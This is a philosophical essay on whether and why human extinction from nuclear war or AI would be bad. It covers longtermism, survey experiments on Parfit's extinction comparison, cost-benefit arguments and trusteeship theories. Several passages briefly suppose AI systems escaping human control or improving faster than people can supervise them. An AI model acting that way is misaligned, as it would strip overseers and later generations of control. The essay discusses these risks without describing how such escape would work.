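If one in a hundred people in a future of a trillion would have a miserable life, there would be 10 billion miserable lives. If miserable lives count against an outcome and happy lives count for nothing, extinction would be better than this future, even though 99 per cent of the people would have been glad to be alive. Roberts describes an even stronger position, accepted by some antinatalists, on which humanity ought to choose extinction even if every additional person would be happy and would make nobody else worse off.

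Longtermists treat results like these as evidence against the asymmetry. Parfit had raised a similar complaint about theories that limit how much good extra happy people can add but not how much harm extra suffering can do. He thought this combination was flawed and led to an absurd conclusion.

A defender of the asymmetry can avoid the conclusion that extinction is attractive by holding that happy lives cancel out miserable ones in the same population but give no reason to create that population. The trillion-person future would then be neither better nor worse than an empty planet. But the million expected lives in the longtermist's calculation would no longer count, so a safety project could be justified only by the good it did for people who will exist anyway. Longtermists find it hard to believe that a future in which nearly everyone flourishes is no better than an empty planet. Defenders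 of the asymmetry can reply that a duty to fill planets with happy people is also hard to believe.

The third premise, that the future would be good on balance, is also open to doubt. In the Journal of Moral Philosophy, Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial, arising from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Impartial reasons may favour survival for now, but Handfield expects them eventually to favour a quicker end. Someone who agreed could support every measure against nuclear war and AI catastrophe this century and reject only the assumption that each extra century adds more value, which much of the longtermist's arithmetic relies on.

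### Small probabilities and vast stakes

Many people accept that future generations matter but distrust calculations based on that premise. Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* contains the boldest version of this reasoning. Schell wrote that the stake in extinction is, humanly speaking, infinite, and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that people should treat possible extinction by nuclear war exactly as they would treat certain extinction.

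Taken literally, this makes it impossible to choose between policies. A treaty that halved the risk of extinction would have infinite expected value, and so would a leaflet that cut the risk by one in a trillion. Longtermists avoid this by using finite numbers, but very large finite numbers cause a related problem, which Bostrom has discussed under the name "Pascal's mugging". Suppose a stranger demands a month's wages and threatens, if refused, to kill a quadrillion people in some distant place. If the victim thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real, the expected number of deaths from refusing is a million, so on the face of it she should pay. Almost nobody would, and a theory that implies she should pay will favour whoever makes the most extravagant claim.

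The usual reply is that the dangers of AI and nuclear war differ from the mugger's threat because their probabilities are not tiny. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) cites a survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk whose median estimate was a 6 per cent chance of extinction this century. People who choose that specialism may be unusually worried, but even a 0.6 per cent chance would justify a serious effort by governments.

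This reply works better for governments than for individuals. The relevant probability is that an action changes the outcome, which can be tiny even when the danger is large. A government can defend a treaty that lowers the risk from 6 to 5 per cent without relying on tiny probabilities. But a donor who gives $100 to a research group may have a chance of one in many billions of averting a catastrophe. Nobody can measure a chance that small, and her estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

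Ignoring probabilities below a fixed threshold, such as one in 100,000, can lead to inconsistent decisions. If a thousand projects each cut the risk by one in a million, together they would cut it by about one in a thousand. A government following this rule would reject each project on its own but accept all of them as a package, although the effects would be the same. Many people also think voting is worthwhile, although each voter has only a tiny chance of deciding an election. Longtermists therefore have a fair case against a fixed threshold. They have a weaker answer to the objection that, when the probabilities are guesses, the exact amount at stake should not decide the matter.

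Schell worried that governments could misuse his argument. If the survival of humanity outweighs everything else, a government could excuse any crime short of extinction by claiming to prevent extinction. He noted that states already abused human rights in the name of national security, and he held that even preventing extinction did not justify committing crimes. A longtermist can accept that limit without changing her view of how great a loss extinction would be.

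### Testing Parfit's prediction

Parfit offered no survey to support his claim that most people would think the first step the larger loss. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the claim in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* on members of the British and American public and on Oxford students. The paper reports a total of 2,507 participants, though the samples it lists for these groups add up to 2,485.

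They first asked 183 Americans about extinction on its own, and 78 per cent called it bad. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 6.0 on how strongly humanity needs to prevent it and 5.7 on whether people have a moral obligation to do so. They also asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, which is close to the longtermist's second premise. The average was 4.5, barely on the "yes" side of the midpoint. People who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse.

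The main experiment randomly assigned 1,251 British adults to one of five versions of Parfit's comparison. In the basic version, participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. Those who ranked them in that order from best to worst then said whether the difference between the first two or the last two was greater. Schubert and his co-authors counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the last two.

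They had replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe", because the pleasant associations of peace might have swayed the answers. They had also left out nuclear war as the cause, and lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99 to 80 per cent to make recovery more plausible. For someone who counts only deaths, the lower figure makes the first step four times as large as the second, rather than 99 times as large.

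The other four versions each changed one feature. One replaced the world's people with the world's zebras. In another, much like Schell's thought experiment, the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. In the third, the basic outcomes stayed the same, but participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future. In the fourth, that future was a very long utopia without war, crime or depression, which humanity would reach unless everyone died.

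The researchers repeated all five versions with 855 American adults. They gave only the basic and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They found these 71 people through social media groups and the newsletter of the effective altruism movement, which promotes evidence-based ways of doing good.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
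|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order.*

Parfit predicted public opinion correctly. Without a prompt, fewer than a quarter of the British and American adults shared his view. Telling people about a utopian future roughly tripled that share. All the increases among the public were statistically significant except the rise from 19 to 29 per cent for the sterilisation scenario in the United States, which narrowly missed the usual standard.

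Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. When nobody dies, or when the victims are zebras, people think more about the species. This is plausible, but the basic version did not mention recovery. A participant who assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing 80 per cent of its people could have counted much of the lost future in the first step. The reminder that recovery was possible may have both corrected this assumption and drawn attention to the long term.

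The percentages also leave out anyone who did not rank the outcomes as expected, including about a third of the Oxford students given the basic version. Counting them makes little difference to the pattern. Among all the British participants in each group, the share who ranked the outcomes as expected and found extinction uniquely bad was 19 per cent with the basic version, 39 per cent with the reminder and 67 per cent with the utopia.

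Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit. The researchers suggest that more careful thought might lead other people to agree too. That is possible, but the high scorers could also have agreed more because of their education or how they read the question. The high rates of agreement among people devoted to reducing existential risk are even harder to interpret, because many of them had probably read Parfit's argument before the experiment.

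These findings don't show whether Parfit was right. A person-affecting theorist could say that the majority answered the basic version correctly and that the utopian version misled people by describing a future that nobody would be around to miss. The researchers never tried a prompt designed to push opinion the other way, such as a reminder that people who never exist cannot suffer from not existing, or a description of a future full of misery. The results do show that lay opinion on this question is unsettled, and a politician could probably get public support for either side by choosing the wording.

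### Later research

By late 2026 no independent team appears to have published a repeat of the three-outcome experiment. The original researchers repeated it themselves with American and student samples, and also ran five supplementary studies. The nearest later work is by Coleman and colleagues, including Caviola from the original team, who studied how highly people prioritise preventing extinction. In their three surveys, two American and one Chinese, between 66 and 70 per cent of participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first is close to the reason Parfit gave for people who care about achievements.

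Participants gave extinction a lower priority than strong longtermists would. Of 185 Americans asked only about extinction, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in the first group put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent and thought it would have to reach 30 per cent to deserve top priority. The figures for the Chinese participants were 15 and 40 per cent. On the expected-value argument, even a 5 per cent chance of losing a trillion lives is as bad as losing 50 billion for certain.

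The team then tried to move people closer to that argument. In one experiment, they first asked half of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of a city of one million would have to be before preventing it deserved top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but it did not change how people divided resources between extinction and other issues. In another, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by stakes. Most passed the practice questions, but their priorities were the same as those of people who had no training. They may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or they may have thought people already in need had a stronger claim.

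In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people preferred a smaller humanity that lasted longer, for example one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ended sooner. A utilitarian who thought the lives equally happy would care only about the total number of lives. People who prefer the longer-lasting humanity seem to value its continuation for its own sake, which is closer to Schell's common world than to Bostrom's arithmetic.

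## The view that people alive today are reason enough to act

If a catastrophe came within the next few decades, most of its victims would be people alive today. Some people think this is reason enough for a large effort to prevent nuclear war and AI disasters, whether or not the generations never born would count as a loss. They can accept that future generations matter, but they claim that a government could ignore those generations completely and still find that it does too little to protect its own citizens.

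### The common-sense case

Carl Shulman, an adviser to the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defended this view in the interview *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). He made two factual claims, that the risk of a disaster that kills billions of living people is alarmingly high and that governments can reduce it at a reasonable cost. Anyone who accepts both claims has the same kind of reason to act as a town has to build flood defences.

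One of Shulman's examples was the American programme that tracks asteroids and comets. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs should arrive in about one century in a million, and that the ruin of civilisation is "probably worth more than one year of GDP". The world economy produces over $100 trillion a year, and a millionth of that is $100 million. Even if civilisation were worth only one year of GDP, it would be worth spending $100 million a century to remove the danger.

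AI and nuclear war are much more likely than an asteroid to cause a catastrophe this century, so the same reasoning supports much larger budgets. But astronomers can find most large asteroids and calculate their paths, while nobody knows with similar confidence what would prevent an AI disaster. Shulman's second claim is therefore harder to defend for AI than for asteroids.

### What a statistical life is

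A year of GDP is a crude measure of what people would lose. American agencies assess safety rules using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death.

Suppose 10,000 people each face a one-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay to reduce small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. Economists estimate it by asking people what they would pay or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they require to service nuclear reactors. American agencies routinely use about $10 million or more, according to *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, an economics paper on how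 much to spend on reducing that risk.

A policy that lowered each of 330 million Americans' chance of death by one in a thousand would prevent 330,000 deaths in expectation. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the policy is worth $3.3 trillion, or $10,000 per American. A government could justify spending up to that amount without counting the benefits to foreigners or anyone born later.

Shulman and Elliott Thornley, then a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, developed this into a detailed argument in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024). They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, they estimate that each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if one happened. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying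 in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster in the next decade at about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then consider a ten-year programme that they expect to cost less than $400 billion. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, research on AI safety, and taking American land-based nuclear missiles off high alert. They calculate its benefits first under cautious assumptions and then under ones they find more reasonable.

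| | Simple example | Cautious version | More reasonable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| An American's chance of dying if it happens | 100% | 5 in 9 | 5 in 9 |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount rate | None | 7% | 3% |
| Benefit to Americans | $3.3 trillion | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |

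At a discount rate of 7 per cent, a life saved in ten years counts for about half as much as a life saved now. Even with this discount, the cautious estimate of the benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost. Shulman and Thornley estimate that people alive in 2025 would account for about 80 per cent of the American years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. Counting only those people reduces the benefit to $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

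The most doubtful number is the 0.1 percentage point cut in risk. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but they have no measurement to support the claim. On their cautious assumptions, the programme would fail the cost-benefit test if it prevented a catastrophe in fewer than about one in 1,600 worlds.

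The argument is less fragile for AI and nuclear weapons than that figure suggests, because nearly all the itemised costs are for protection against pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow at most about $10 billion each for the nuclear measures and for AI safety and governance. On the cautious assumptions, that $20 billion would be worth spending if it cut the risk by about one in 32,000, but not if it increased the risk.

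Shulman and Thornley argue that governments have not already taken this bargain because few people have a personal interest in working for a safer world. Many would benefit from one, but a campaigner bears much of the burden and gets only a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians also gain little from preventing a disaster that voters do not expect.

### When everyone could die at once

The value of a statistical life is estimated from what people pay to reduce small risks, and it gives strange results for large ones. A woman might pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death. Multiplication implies that she would pay $1 million to remove a one-in-ten risk, but she probably doesn't have $1 million. All Americans together would have to pay $330 trillion, more than the United States produces in ten years. The method is therefore safer for valuing a one-in-a-thousand reduction in risk than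 for valuing the removal of the whole risk.

Even small risks can justify large payments. *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* cites an earlier calculation that Americans would have given up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid Covid-19, assuming it killed 0.44 per cent of them. The country actually spent about 4 per cent of GDP to limit the damage.

Another difficulty is that the method assigns the same value to a pollution rule that prevents 330,000 deaths scattered across the country and a treaty that removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of everyone dying. Most people who die from pollution leave behind a working society, with relatives and colleagues who can raise their children and finish their work. Extinction would leave nobody to do this. When a father accepts lower pay for a safer job, we can infer from his choice how much he values his own safety, and perhaps his family's need for him, but not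 what he would pay to prevent his daughter and everyone he knows from dying on the same day. The standard figure may therefore be too low for extinction even if we count only the living.

### Whose lives the experts mean

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought this kind of argument to a mass audience in September 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly.

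Coxon's "our lives" and "us all" mean people now living, and he did not mention children, grandchildren or later generations. This fits his timetable, since if AI killed everyone by the end of the decade, more than nine in ten of the victims would have been alive when he resigned. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he said he was "definitely a doomer" if that means someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing". Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team in late August, also wrote that "we may not survive this".

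Coxon had read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, so he encountered the longtermist case early. He still chose to argue that members of the public should worry about their own deaths. That argument is easier to follow and needs no theory about people who never exist.

Some of Coxon's critics called his resignation part of a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. He said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people who work on AI safety. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up a financial reason to exaggerate the power of the company's products. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about dates. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, but he fears later systems that improve themselves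 faster than people can supervise them.

Other people do mention their families, but they don't all mean living relatives. David Africa, one of the young people close to the AI laboratories whom Twyman quotes, sees "a good chance that we all die" within about five years and urges "all my friends and family" to think about how their lives would change. Those friends and relatives are alive, as are Molly Kinder's children. Twyman, however, considered flying to a rally in Britain for the sake of grandchildren not yet born.

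Common Dreams reports Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. In that warning, Hinton does not specify whose lives he has in mind. Even if Congress has only a year to act, the worst harm could fall on people born decades later.

Coxon addressed his main appeal to other researchers. Fortune (2026) said his message would have been more valuable if it had offered more than that, and noted that others were telling the public to call their legislators. Shulman and Thornley's argument suits legislators better, because it gives them a budget and a method that their agencies already use.

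### If the danger is a century away

The case weakens the later the catastrophe is expected. A child born in 2026 would be 100 years old in 2126, so a catastrophe that year would kill almost nobody alive today. The 80 per cent share that Shulman and Thornley calculate for 2035 would fall nearly to zero. Discounting weakens the case further, because a life saved 100 years from now counts for about a nineteenth of a life saved today at 3 per cent a year, and less than an eight-hundredth at 7 per cent.

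Counting only the interests of people alive today is not a serious problem for a danger that continues from year to year. If a nuclear war could happen in any decade, each generation has a selfish reason to reduce the risk during its own lifetime. The problem arises when living people create a danger that will harm only their successors, as lock-in could. If a permanent regime pleased everyone alive in 2040 but made life terrible for people born much later, the interests of people alive today would give little reason to prevent it.

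If people act because they care about what happens after their deaths, they are acting on intergenerational concern, and the argument no longer rests only on the interests of the living.

### Refuges

Some protections do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley call them "pure longtermist goods", and their main example is a refuge, a large shelter whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. By their figures, the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade is a little under 2 per cent, so a perfect refuge with 1,000 places would save about 19 lives in expectation, worth roughly $190 million. A sealed settlement with its own food and power could easily cost more than that. For a longtermist, however, the refuge could be worth much more, because its 1,000 survivors might be the ancestors of everyone who lived afterwards.

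Shulman and Thornley propose justifying government spending on refuges by counting what citizens would pay for moral reasons. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings, it similarly considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year for the long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

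This is a practical answer, but it makes protecting later people depend on how generous living people feel. Shulman and Thornley are optimistic, partly because reminding people of the long term changed many answers in Schubert and colleagues' experiment. The training that Coleman and colleagues tried is less encouraging, because it left people's priorities unchanged. Still, $5 a year is little to ask, and a person could agree to it while ranking extinction well below healthcare.

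### Risks that the living might accept

Living people could also have reason to take a gamble that later people would refuse. Suppose a man of 75 expects to live another ten years. An AI system would give him 20 years instead if it worked and kill everyone if it failed. If he considered only the length of his own life, he should accept any chance of extinction below 50 per cent. His four-year-old granddaughter might expect another 80 years without the system and 100 with it, so by the same reasoning she should refuse any risk above 20 per cent. A person due to be born in 2100 might get the same life-extending medicine anyway if researchers took longer to develop it, and would have much less reason to accept the gamble.

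Concern for people alive today can therefore support speed as well as caution. Prospect quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", which could include the lives of people who are sick today. Whether he is right depends on how large AI's benefits are and how much danger a delay would remove.

The 75-year-old man may care more about his granddaughter than about ten extra years of life, and polls on slowing AI suggest that most Americans are not eager to take the risk. But if they change their minds, anyone who counts only the interests of the living has to accept their decision.

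### How much longtermism adds

Shulman and Thornley think that a government following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one following strong longtermism. One reason is that many of the same projects are worth funding under both approaches. Research that stops an AI from killing people in 2035 also protects everyone who might live after 2035, even if the government funding it cares only about preventing the deaths in 2035.

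The other reason is that each extra project tends to achieve less. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, so the total risk is 1 per cent. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and reduce the total to 0.5 per cent. An early-warning system that halved the second chance would then remove only another 0.25 percentage points, although it would have removed 0.5 on its own. If the best projects have already been funded on cost-benefit grounds, the expensive ones that only a longtermist would add have less risk left to remove.

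Shulman and Thornley also argue that a strong longtermist policy would ask too much of voters. It could cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or pay researchers large salaries to work on something other than a slightly dangerous technology. A democratic government that tried this would lose most of its support. They therefore want longtermists to persuade citizens to care more about the future, but to commit to not pushing governments beyond what citizens are willing to pay for.

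Nuclear weapons are an exception to the general agreement. A full-scale nuclear war is much more likely than one from which humanity never recovers. Preventing nuclear war saves many living people for each dollar spent but does less to reduce existential risk, so a strong longtermist with a fixed budget would probably move money from that work to AI and pandemics. A government that counted only its living citizens would spend more of the same budget on preventing nuclear war.

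The claim that longtermism adds little is persuasive for research, monitoring and treaties, whose cost to people alive today is modest. It is less persuasive for a decision to delay advanced AI by decades. Shulman and Thornley admit that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of cures and longer lives. A longtermist might accept that loss for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, while a government that considered only its living citizens might reasonably refuse.

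## The view that each generation holds the world in trust

A government that counts only its living citizens has little reason to prevent a disaster in 2150. Many people would call that unfair to whoever is alive then, regardless of how the harms and benefits add up. On the trusteeship view they are right, because each generation may use the world but must pass it on in good condition. Unlike many longtermists, defenders of this view do not aim to maximize total welfare. They would not ask the living to impoverish themselves for trillions of possible people, or let one generation ruin the next to make a later century richer.

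### What a fair generation would save

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of fairness between generations in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, talents or place in history. Someone who could be living in either 1900 or 2300 would reject a rule that let each generation use up everything it had. They would also reject a rule that kept early generations poor to enrich later ones, which Rawls thought could be required if the goal were to maximize total happiness.

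She would choose Rawls's just savings principle. It requires each generation to preserve the gains of culture, maintain its just institutions, and add some capital for its successors. Once just institutions are secure, generations must still maintain them but need not add more capital.

Rawls had trouble explaining why the choosers would save anything. He supposed that they all belonged to one generation, without knowing which. Earlier generations had already saved or failed to save, so the choosers could agree not to save without losing anything. At first Rawls assumed that they cared about their descendants, which made justice depend on affection. He later required them to choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. This answer is better because it gives even people without children a reason to save.

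Rawls was writing about capital, but his test also applies to dangers. A woman born in 2026 would find it hard to endorse a rule that let people build any weapon that made them safer and left their successors to manage it, though she might if she believed that the bomb had prevented a third world war. Uncontrolled AI is easier to judge, because Rawls valued just institutions above extra wealth. An AI system that made everyone rich but that no parliament or court could restrain would therefore be a bad inheritance.

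Rawls's test helps more with deciding what to leave to later people than with deciding whether there should be any, so it does not fit extinction well. His choosers know that they exist in some generation, so none of them risks never being born. Parfit objected that this is like choosing rules that disadvantage women while knowing that one is a man. But if the choosers had to allow for the possibility of never existing, they might favour a world with as many people as possible, which leads back towards the Repugnant Conclusion.

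### Gambling with humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas started with humanity's survival. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that older moral theories assumed human acts had mostly local effects, and that modern technology had made this assumption false. He proposed that people should act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". The word "genuine" rules out a future in which people survive as the permanent subjects of a machine or a tyrant.

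Jonas compared this responsibility to a parent's responsibility for a newborn. The baby has made no bargain and can give nothing in return, but its need is enough to create a duty. He thought the living owed it to the idea of humanity to keep human beings in existence, though he did not think unborn people had a right to be born.

Jonas also held that when the whole of humanity is at stake, people should give a gloomy forecast more weight than a hopeful one. He thought people could gamble with their own savings but not with everyone's existence to make life better. Suppose a company had a system with a 90 per cent chance of ending all disease and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. Someone calculating expected value would need to know how much good the cures would do before deciding whether to use it. Jonas's rule would forbid using it however great the benefit.

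But Jonas allowed an exception for gambles taken to avert a supreme evil, but not to pursue a great improvement. Both nuclear states and AI companies can try to use this exception. Governments have defended the bomb as protection against conquest and slavery. By Coxon's account, people at Anthropic raced because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly, so they too could claim to be preventing something worse.

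The rule also can't settle the choice when every option carries some risk of extinction. If advanced AI might kill everyone but might also stop an engineered plague, refusing to build it is a gamble too. People then have to compare probabilities, which Jonas had hoped to avoid. His rule is most convincing when refusing is safe and means giving up only a benefit.

### Options, quality and access

Edith Brown Weiss, an American international lawyer, turned trusteeship into principles that officials could apply. In *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989), she described each generation as both a beneficiary and a trustee of the planet. She argued that each generation should conserve *options*, so that later people have enough natural and cultural variety to solve their own problems and pursue their own values. It should also conserve *quality*, by passing on the planet in no worse condition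 than it received it, and *access*, by giving all its members a fair share of what earlier generations left.

Plutonium, the explosive material in many warheads, illustrates the first two principles. Its most common weapons isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so half of any made in 1960 will remain around the year 26,000, some 800 generations later. A government can dismantle a warhead fairly quickly, but somebody must then guard or dispose of the plutonium, and the people who inherit that task never had the protection the warhead was supposed to provide.

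An AI that escaped human control could take away all of later generations' options at once. An AI controlled by a few people might leave behind excellent medicine and clean air but still violate the principle of access. Brown Weiss's first principle also counts against permanently fixing today's values, because later people could not then pursue their own.

She gave less guidance on trade-offs. Almost any large decision closes some options and opens others. The physicists who made the bomb possible, for example, also made nuclear power possible. Some options are also not worth having. Knowing how to build a nuclear weapon gives later people a choice that many of them would probably rather not have.

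### Why the living need later people

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that the living depend on posterity, though people usually think of the dependence as running the other way. He asked readers to imagine that they would live a normal lifespan but that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after they died. He also considered P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but no more babies are born.

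Scheffler thought that many people in these worlds would lose heart. A cancer researcher whose work might take fifty years would have little reason to go on. A historian, a composer or a couple handing down a family tradition might also find the work emptier, even though it has no set end point. He pointed out that everyone now alive will die anyway, and that people bear this fairly calmly. If the end of births would distress them more, in some ways strangers who do not exist yet matter more to them than their own survival.

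The childless world resembles Schell's thought experiment about a sterilising substance, but Scheffler used it to ask how the prospect of extinction would affect living people, rather than Schell's question of what extinction would destroy. Scheffler's answer gives a selfish person a reason to care about a nuclear war or AI catastrophe that happens after her death, because much of what she does today gets its point from people who will come later.

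Scheffler had no experimental evidence for his conjecture about how people would react. In replies in the same book, Harry Frankfurt thought that friendship, music and the relief of pain would keep their value. Susan Wolf doubted that despair would be the right response, since people in the last generation would still need comfort and could give it.

Scheffler's argument also provides no standard of fairness. People living under a permanent tyranny could still play Bach and cure cancer, so they might keep our projects alive while living badly themselves. Nor is it clear how his reasoning applies if AI systems replaced humanity and continued its science. A mathematician might be content for an AI to finish her proof, but a mother teaching her daughter the family's language probably would not be content for an AI to carry it on.

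### The missing vote

Future generations will bear risks they had no chance to refuse. Global Policy Forum, which monitors the United Nations, published a description of them as "essentially voiceless and largely unrepresented in decision-making". A family living near a missile base can vote, protest, sue or move away, but someone born in 2100 can do none of these about a decision that a company or a president makes in 2026.

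Stated so simply, the argument would rule out too much. Nobody born in 2100 will have consented to today's sewers, vaccines or constitutions either. If lack of consent made an act wrong, everything with lasting effects would be wrong, including most of what later people will be grateful for.

In a better version, the test is what later people would have good reason to accept. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient without her consent to save her life, but may not test a dangerous drug on her for the benefit of other patients. By this standard, a generation may impose a risk mainly for the good of the people who will bear it, but not mainly for its own good.

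Defenders of nuclear deterrence can argue that it meets this standard if it prevented a great war and so spared people born afterwards. The heads of AI companies can argue that later people will get most of the benefits of AI. That may be true, but slower and safer development could give them most of the same benefits. The consent argument is therefore a stronger objection to developing AI hastily than to developing it at all.

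Many living people also have no vote on these matters. A farmer in Kenya has no say over American missiles or a Californian company's next AI model. Giving votes to the unborn might not solve the problem. If a trillion people might live in the future and each had a vote, they would outvote the 8 billion people alive today in every election, and the trustee's limited duties would become the unlimited ones the view was meant to avoid.

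### Whom a risky choice wrongs

A trustee owes duties to somebody. Parfit's *non-identity problem* raises a serious difficulty for this idea, and one of his cases concerns nuclear waste.

A country must choose between two energy policies. One is safe. The other gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for a century, but requires burying radioactive waste in ground that will be stable for only a few hundred years. The country chooses the risky policy. Many centuries later, an earthquake opens the site, and the radiation kills thousands of people.

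Suppose one of the victims, Maya, dies at 40 after a life she was glad to have. Under the safe policy, people would have taken different jobs, lived in different towns and married different partners. Even couples who met anyway would have conceived their children at different moments, from different eggs and sperm. After several centuries, probably nobody born under one policy would have been born under the other. So if the country had chosen safety, Maya would never have existed, and someone else, Tom, would have lived to 80.

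The risky policy is not worse for Maya, who would otherwise never have lived, or for Tom, who never exists. The people already alive gained from it. On the person-affecting view, it is therefore hard to find anyone for whom the choice was worse. Yet most people think the country acted wrongly. A race to build advanced AI would change who meets whom at least as much as an energy policy would, so a company could use the same defence against anyone harmed a century later.

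The defence has limits. If a man hides a bomb with a ten-year timer in a school, he may kill a child who had not been conceived when he hid it. He cannot claim that she owes him her life, because hiding the bomb did not affect who was born. The defence also fails for a president who fires missiles in 2060 and kills people already alive, and for a government that neglects a faulty warning system and endangers its own citizens. The non-identity problem is hardest to answer when a decision's victims live long afterwards.

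Parfit's own solution was to stop looking for a victim. He held that if the same number of people would live under either policy, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. Tom's 80 years are better than Maya's 40, so the safe policy is better. But this principle covers only same-number cases, and a nuclear war or a long AI boom would change how many people live. Parfit needed a further theory for such cases, which he called Theory X and never found.

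Other philosophers argue that Maya has a complaint. James Woodward argued that an act can violate someone's rights even if she would not otherwise exist, and Elizabeth Harman argued that causing a person pain or early death harms her whatever the alternative was. Critics reply that Maya is glad to be alive and would not want the policy undone, but she may still have a complaint. A woman whose parents met in a refugee camp owes her existence to a war, and she can still condemn it. The comparison is imperfect because the war also wronged people who would have lived anyway, while the waste policy may not have wronged any such people.

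The most useful reply for trusteeship comes from Brown Weiss, who assigned rights to generations as groups. A trustee might manage a fund for whoever attends a particular school in 2150. He knows none of the pupils and may influence which families move to the district, but he still must not steal the money, because his duty is to whoever the pupils turn out to be. A strict person-affecting theorist can object that a group has no welfare apart from its members. David Boonin, who wrote a book on the non-identity problem, concluded that choices like the country's are not wrong.

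The trust fund is a good model for plutonium and dangerous AI, because people will be there to inherit them. It works less well for extinction, which would leave no beneficiaries. Jonas and Scheffler avoid this problem because their arguments don't depend on there being an individual whom extinction would wrong.

### Nuclear weapons in international law

Lawyers took up the idea of duties to posterity while philosophers were still debating it. In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. The court answered in a non-binding advisory opinion (International Court of Justice, 1996). The judges found that using the weapons "would be a serious danger to future generations", since radiation could damage food and marine life and cause "genetic defects and illness". They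 thought it imperative to take account of the weapons' "ability to cause damage to generations to come".

The court's genetic claim was about what radiation could do. Long-term studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have not found a clear increase in inherited disease. The court's wider point, that nobody can contain the destructive power of nuclear weapons "in either space or time", does not depend on the genetic claim.

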